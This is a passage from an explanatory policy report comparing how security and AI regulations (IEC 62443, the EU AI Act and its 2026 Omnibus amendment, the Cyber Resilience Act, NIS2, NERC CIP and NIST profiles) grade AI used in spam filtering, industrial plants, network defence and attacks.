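| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
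| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same knowledge and strong motivation |

RAND's five levels for model weights follow the same principle.

The two ways of grading can disagree. Suppose a water company has a model that sets the chlorine dose at a remote treatment plant with no outside connection. A successful attack would do $10 million of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The company also has a spam filter. Spammers get 50,000 messages a year past it, and each wastes $0.20 of somebody's time. The expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases.

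The chlorine dosing model ranks high and the spam filter ranks low when they are ranked by potential harm. The order reverses when they are ranked by likely attacker, because professional spammers try to get past the filter every day, while the only threat the dosing model ever faces may be a careless technician. A company that considered only attackers would therefore leave the chlorine almost unprotected. If it considered only harm, it might never test its filter against a competent spammer.

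Using both grades makes sense because they help with different decisions. The harm grade can help engineers decide how many independent safeguards to put between a wrong output and an injury, and the attacker grade can help them decide how hard testers should try to break the system. In practice the two schemes are closer than the example implies, because engineers who choose a target level under IEC 62443 also have to assess the consequences of an attack.

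Neither scheme was written for learned models. IEC 62443 requires a control system to check the syntax and content of its inputs, but the white-box attackers in Erba and colleagues' study picked false readings from each sensor's normal range, which a simple range check would accept. Level 3 equipment would make the sensors harder to reach, but an attacker who reached them could fool the detector just as easily.

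### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, AI can fall into this category either because it is in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

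Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later training. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, though it doesn't name prompt injection.

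The European standards that should make "appropriate" testable are late. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an independent assessment body. The provider of a model for a waterworks therefore assesses its own compliance, and could declare the model robust without any outsider having tested it with inputs designed to cause errors.

### Which models in a plant count?

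Much depends on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

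The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A pressure sensor that uses AI to monitor water pressure | Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting energy demand to optimise the grid |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Warning grid operators of an impending outage |
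| Cameras and radar that protect a site's perimeter | Monitoring a grid's communication networks for intruders |

CISA's generator model would probably fall outside the category if it only wrote a weekly report, but would fall within it if it could trip the generator. To that extent, classification under the Act depends on what a system is allowed to do as well as on its purpose.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It puts anomaly detection for a power grid in the first group if the model supports decisions about critical functions, and in the second if a human operator checks the anomalies and the model only adds information to the decision. Most grid operators would struggle to say which description fits their system. The second also relies heavily on the human check, which often fails when the model's advice is wrong.

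Recital 55, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, also makes it unclear which AI systems count as safety components. In the extract that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, safety components protect infrastructure directly but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this could include an AI alarm on a generator but exclude the more dangerous AI that runs the generator. The new definition suggests that the controlling AI is included, because its failure could endanger people or property.

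McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as a narrow gateway, since a system has to meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. The guidelines date from May, two months before the Omnibus, and may still change. They are not binding in any case, as only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

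### The new dates, and what they leave out

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the main duties for uses in Annex III would have applied. Infrastructure operators and their suppliers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For AI in regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The EU has also moved machinery, which includes much industrial equipment, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by the same date.

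Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same design. A vendor that sells its first anomaly detector in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2035 without meeting Article 15. Lawyers may well argue about whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

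Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of the system's age. This deadline would probably cover a detector used by a city's water department but might not cover the same detector at a private water company, even though the risk to customers is the same.

### Does the Act require least where stakes are high?

The Commission lists spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act sets almost no duties. Three kinds of AI with much higher stakes can face about as few.

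Recital 55 of the EU AI Act states that components intended solely for cybersecurity, such as AI that only defends networks, should not qualify as safety components. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains a matter for the member states. A penetration tester's hacking agent is a civilian product and so within the Act's scope, but Annex III does not list its use among the high-risk uses.

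The exclusion for cybersecurity may be narrower than it looks. The Commission's example is a tool that alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. Software that can disconnect the server controlling a city's pumps differs from that example because a false alarm could stop the water. Under the amended Article 6, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies as a safety component. The exclusion is in a recital, which cannot override an article, so a vendor of automatic response software would be unwise to rely on it alone.

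Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. It classes antivirus software and intrusion detectors as important products, and it requires an outside body to assess the detectors. An intrusion detector can therefore face more independent scrutiny than a model that sets the chlorine dose in a town's water. But the law sets no minimum for how much disguised traffic a detector must catch.

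Under the Omnibus, if a high-risk AI system meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, regulators must also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves duplicate paperwork, but the provider still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

The NIS2 Directive regulates operators rather than products. It requires energy, water, transport and digital companies to manage their cyber risks in proportion to their exposure and to the likelihood and severity of incidents, including the effects on society. These duties cover an operator's AI however the vendor labels it. The directive generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover, which will include some small water suppliers. A related law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, requires designated operators to prepare for other hazards, such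 as floods and sabotage.

Far fewer rules apply to AI used in attacks. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the buildings that house them, which makes it harder to steal a model that is good at hacking. EU export rules also control some intrusion software. But NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act have their own exclusions for defence and national security, so only national rules and international law apply to an AI agent that a state uses for attacks.

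On its own, the Act therefore requires the least of some high-stakes uses. Other laws require ordinary cybersecurity for civilian defence, but little protection against attacks that fool the model itself. EU law sets almost no requirements for military attack, and was never meant to set them.

### The United States relies mostly on advice

FIPS 199 binds federal agencies, not private utilities. Large electricity companies must follow security rules called NERC CIP, which grade equipment as low, medium or high by its possible effect on the grid. Roughly speaking, a power plant reaches the medium level at 1,500 MW.

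Grading each site separately can miss a flaw that many sites share. Fifty 100 MW generators at separate sites could each count as low impact, even if they all run the same AI model. Water companies have no comparable federal security standard, although a 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies.

For AI itself, NIST has three projects under way. The most relevant is the profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that Sheh and Stanley announced in April 2026. They want it to stress robustness against adversaries at every stage of a system's life, and to tailor risk management to old equipment, scattered sites and limited staff. Their examples include plant monitoring hardened against adversarial input and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully while alerting a supervisor. The concept note contains no graded requirements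 and no publication date. NIST is recruiting interested organisations to comment as the work proceeds, according to its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

The second project is further along. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. This "Cyber AI Profile" applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. None of these areas covers AI that an organisation itself uses to attack.

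These areas also don't separate low-stakes uses of AI from high-stakes ones. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the area for securing AI covers both AI that balances loads on power grids and AI used in customer service. A utility would have to decide for itself how much more security the grid AI needs.

The third project, a set of control overlays for AI, could connect AI to the harm grades of FIPS 199. Megas and colleagues mention that NIST is developing these overlays, which adapt its main catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's original proposal covered generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Federal agencies already select controls from the catalogue by low, moderate or high impact, so an overlay could list what to add for a predictive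 model in a high-impact system. Until NIST finishes the overlays, agencies have to decide what to add themselves.

Congress has gone further for military AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to adopt an AI security policy covering threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and model theft. The department must also create a security framework for the AI it buys, with stricter requirements where theft or tampering would put national security at greater risk. The framework covers military systems that the EU's AI Act excludes, but it doesn't apply to civilian operators such as a city waterworks, and it binds suppliers only once the department writes the requirements into contracts.

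The joint guidance on AI in OT is also voluntary. CISA and its partners "encourage" operators to follow its principles, but ignoring them breaks no law. Such guidance can still matter if insurers, customers or courts come to treat it as ordinary good practice.

### A baseline for every model

The European standards body ETSI instead sets one baseline for AI models and systems generally. Its standard EN 304 223, which grew out of a British code of practice, has 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and the end of a system's life. Among other things, developers and operators should assess threats such as poisoning and prompt injection, keep track of their data and models, and dispose of both securely.

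With a baseline, nobody has to argue about which category a system belongs to. A spam filter's developer can meet much of it with ordinary good practice. The baseline is also voluntary and sets only minimum requirements. Meeting it does not show that a model can safely control a generator, so a buyer would be seriously mistaken to treat the standard as a certificate of safety.

### The case for graded rules, and what a label misses

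Rules should be stricter for more dangerous AI systems, because a uniform rule tends to be ruinously expensive for harmless systems or far too weak for dangerous ones. Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI components, of which 20 could injure someone, and a thorough attack test costs $50,000. Testing every component would cost $100 million, while testing only the 20 would cost $1 million. If the company spread that $1 million evenly across all 2,000, each would get $500, which might pay for an automated scan.

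The rules may also need to be binding, because a utility that bears only part of the harm from an attack may not follow advice that is expensive to implement.

A label describes what a component is for, but the component's stakes also depend on what relies on it. One of the Commission's examples is a human-supervised model that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on a grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. It still classes the model as not high-risk because the model's link to the harm is indirect, though that would not deter an attacker.

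Duties under the Act can shift when somebody changes a component's purpose. If a utility makes an advisory model high-risk by connecting it to a breaker, the utility takes on the duties of a provider. The original vendor then has to share documentation and known failure modes. But the Omnibus keeps an exception for a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor will put this restriction in every contract, which could leave the utility with all the legal duties of a provider and few of the documents needed to fulfil them.

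Stakes that a component inherits from the systems relying on it are harder to detect, because they can rise without any change to the component. For example, a spam filter may protect a control engineer's password, but its vendor may not know who reads the mail. It would be unreasonable to hold the vendor responsible for everything that depends on the filter, directly or indirectly, at every customer.

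The duty to follow those chains fits better with the operator, who can see them. NIS2 comes closest to this approach, although it gives no detail on AI. IEC 62443 offers a workable method, because engineers set a security target for a whole zone and control the connections between zones. An operator could apply both ideas to AI by listing what relies on each component, grading the component by the worst harm it could cause that no independent check would stop, and repeating the exercise whenever a connection or a permission changes. Regulators could inspect the list. The exercise would take more work than reading a label, and small utilities would need help with it.

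The four uses come out very differently under the existing schemes:

| Scheme | Status | Spam filter | AI in a plant | AI that defends networks | AI used for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Binding on US federal agencies | Usually low | Often moderate or high | Depends on what it can disconnect | Separate rules for national security systems |
| NERC CIP | Binding on US power companies | Generally outside | Low, medium or high by effect on the grid | Covered if it protects graded equipment | Outside |
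| EU AI Act | Binding; main duties from December 2027 | Almost no duties | High-risk if a safety component | Usually not high-risk | Military use excluded; testers' agents not listed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding; mostly from December 2027 | Covered if sold as a product | Covered if sold as a product | Outside assessment for intrusion detectors | Commercial tools covered; defence excluded |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Operator's duty, by risk | Operator's duty, by risk | Operator's duty, by risk | Defence and national security excluded |
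| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | Binds the Defense Department; suppliers through contracts | If the department buys it | If the department buys it | If the department buys it | If the department buys it |
| IEC 62443 | Advice, unless a law or contract requires it | Outside | Level 1 to 4 for each zone | Covered inside plant zones | Outside |
| NIST profiles and overlays | Advice, still in development | General AI security | General AI security, with a dedicated profile planned | AI-enabled defence | Only defence against it |
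| Joint OT guidance | Advice | Outside | Covered | Covered where it forms part of OT | Outside |
| ETSI baseline | Advice | Same baseline | Same baseline | Same baseline | Same baseline, if the developer adopts it |
| **Missing** | | A higher grade when something important relies on it | A measurable standard for resisting adaptive attacks | Required tests of evasion and of provoked false alarms | Independent checks on state programmes |
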